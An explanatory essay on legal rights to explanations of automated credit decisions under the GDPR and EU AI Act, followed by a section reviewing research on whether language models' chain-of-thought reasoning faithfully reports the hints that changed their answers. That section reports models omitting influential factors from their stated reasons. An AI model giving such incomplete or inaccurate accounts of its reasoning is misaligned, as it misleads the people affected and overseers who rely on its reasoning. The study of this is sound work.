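Publishing a program doesn't make it readable. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software that identifies fake reviews, warns of both faithful explanations that nobody can use and user-friendly ones that have little connection to what the model did. European judges have faced both problems in one case.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The main judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a bad risk. The firm later sent her a score and told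 her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But that score indicated very good credit, so the explanation seemed to describe a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

The Vienna court handling the dispute appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula and her value for each factor in it. He also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores covering a year, so she could check whether it had applied the formula consistently. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

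The Court of Justice held that merely communicating "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. If trade secrets are involved, the firm must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see.

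The judgment therefore rejects the complete causal account as an explanation for the person affected, but it doesn't accept a merely plausible story either. It also allows the Vienna court to find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. Because the decision is left to the Vienna court, the judgment doesn't establish that a counterfactual is always enough.

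A bank that told Ana its one-sentence rule would probably meet this standard, since the Court objected to complex formulas. The judgment doesn't discuss LIME or SHAP. A bank that relied on either would presumably have to show that the resulting explanation reflects what its program did, which would be difficult if it had never checked the explanation against the program's behavior.

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets them demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, when a decision based on their output has legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if the decision isn't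 fully automated.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet, because Article 86 formally applies but relies on a high-risk classification that does not yet apply. The current version of the Act's timetable, in *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and makes no exception for Article 86. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

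For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed sections take effect, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private bank that made no significant changes to its program might therefore never owe Ana an explanation under Article 86, although she could still rely on the GDPR if the program made the decision by itself.

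### A language model's account of its own reasoning

If the bank used a language model to assess loans, it could ask the model why it had refused Ana. Many models also write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that a model's internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly. Researchers therefore usually judge whether this text is faithful by looking for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

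One common experiment uses hints. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when hints changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the result as less than 20%, which was true of many individual types of hint but not of these averages.)

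*Lie to Me* (2026), a later study, reports a very different figure for one of the same models: DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it had an influence. Such rates can vary with the questions, the wording of the hints and what counts as an acknowledgement, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. Both models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

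The result also depends on which text people read. Reasoning models often produce a long "thinking" text, followed by a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model (one that anybody can download):

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
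| In both the thinking text and the answer | 32.4% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read the thinking text would have found the hint in about 88% of these cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the answer. If a bank sent Ana only the final answer, she could miss a factor that its staff could see.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in 71 pairs of responses where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Excluding the parts where the model named its sources, the two chains of thought were 96% as similar as chains that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed when its answer did. This is suggestive, but two texts about the same question will share much of their content whatever they conclude, just as letters approving and rejecting Ana's loan would both mention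 her income and debts.

A language model's reasoning can omit a hint and still give a real cause of its decision. Suppose a bank employee adds a note to Ana's file saying that the manager expects a refusal. The model refuses her and cites only her debts, but it would have approved her without the note. Its reasoning then leaves out a difference-maker and fails to explain why it refused her rather than approving her. But the debts may have mattered too. If the model would have approved her with the note and no debts, then the debts were a real cause, and the explanation was incomplete in the same way as one that cites only Laura's gene variant.

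*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as *complete* if it captures everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer, and *necessary* if altering it would change the answer. An omitted hint shows that the chain of thought was incomplete, but not that it was unnecessary, let alone that the model was trying to hide something.

Some of the switches to the hinted answer may happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9% of questions when researchers ask again without a hint, and its new answers are spread evenly over the three other options. It will then switch to the hinted option by chance on about 3% of questions. If it switches to that option on 15% of questions when the hint is present, about a fifth of those switches are due to chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to disclose. Chen and colleagues corrected for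 this, but a study that doesn't will make models look less faithful than they are.

Hints of this kind are also very easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it has little need to mention the hint. In 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested clues that took several steps to use and found that models nearly always wrote those steps down. So a model that rarely acknowledges simple hints may still be unable to carry out a complicated plan without showing signs of it in its reasoning. But a bias against an applicant's postcode may be as simple to apply as a professor's opinion, and Ana would most want to know about that kind of factor.

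A correct answer does not show that a model's stated reasons are the real ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that its measure of unfaithfulness for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80) but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right.

A better check is to treat the stated reasons as predictions. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the bank's model gives Ana's debts as the reason for refusing her, the bank can lower them in a copy of her file and run it again. If the model still refuses her, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it approves her, the debts did matter, but the bank will learn whether the manager's note also mattered only if it thinks to remove that too.
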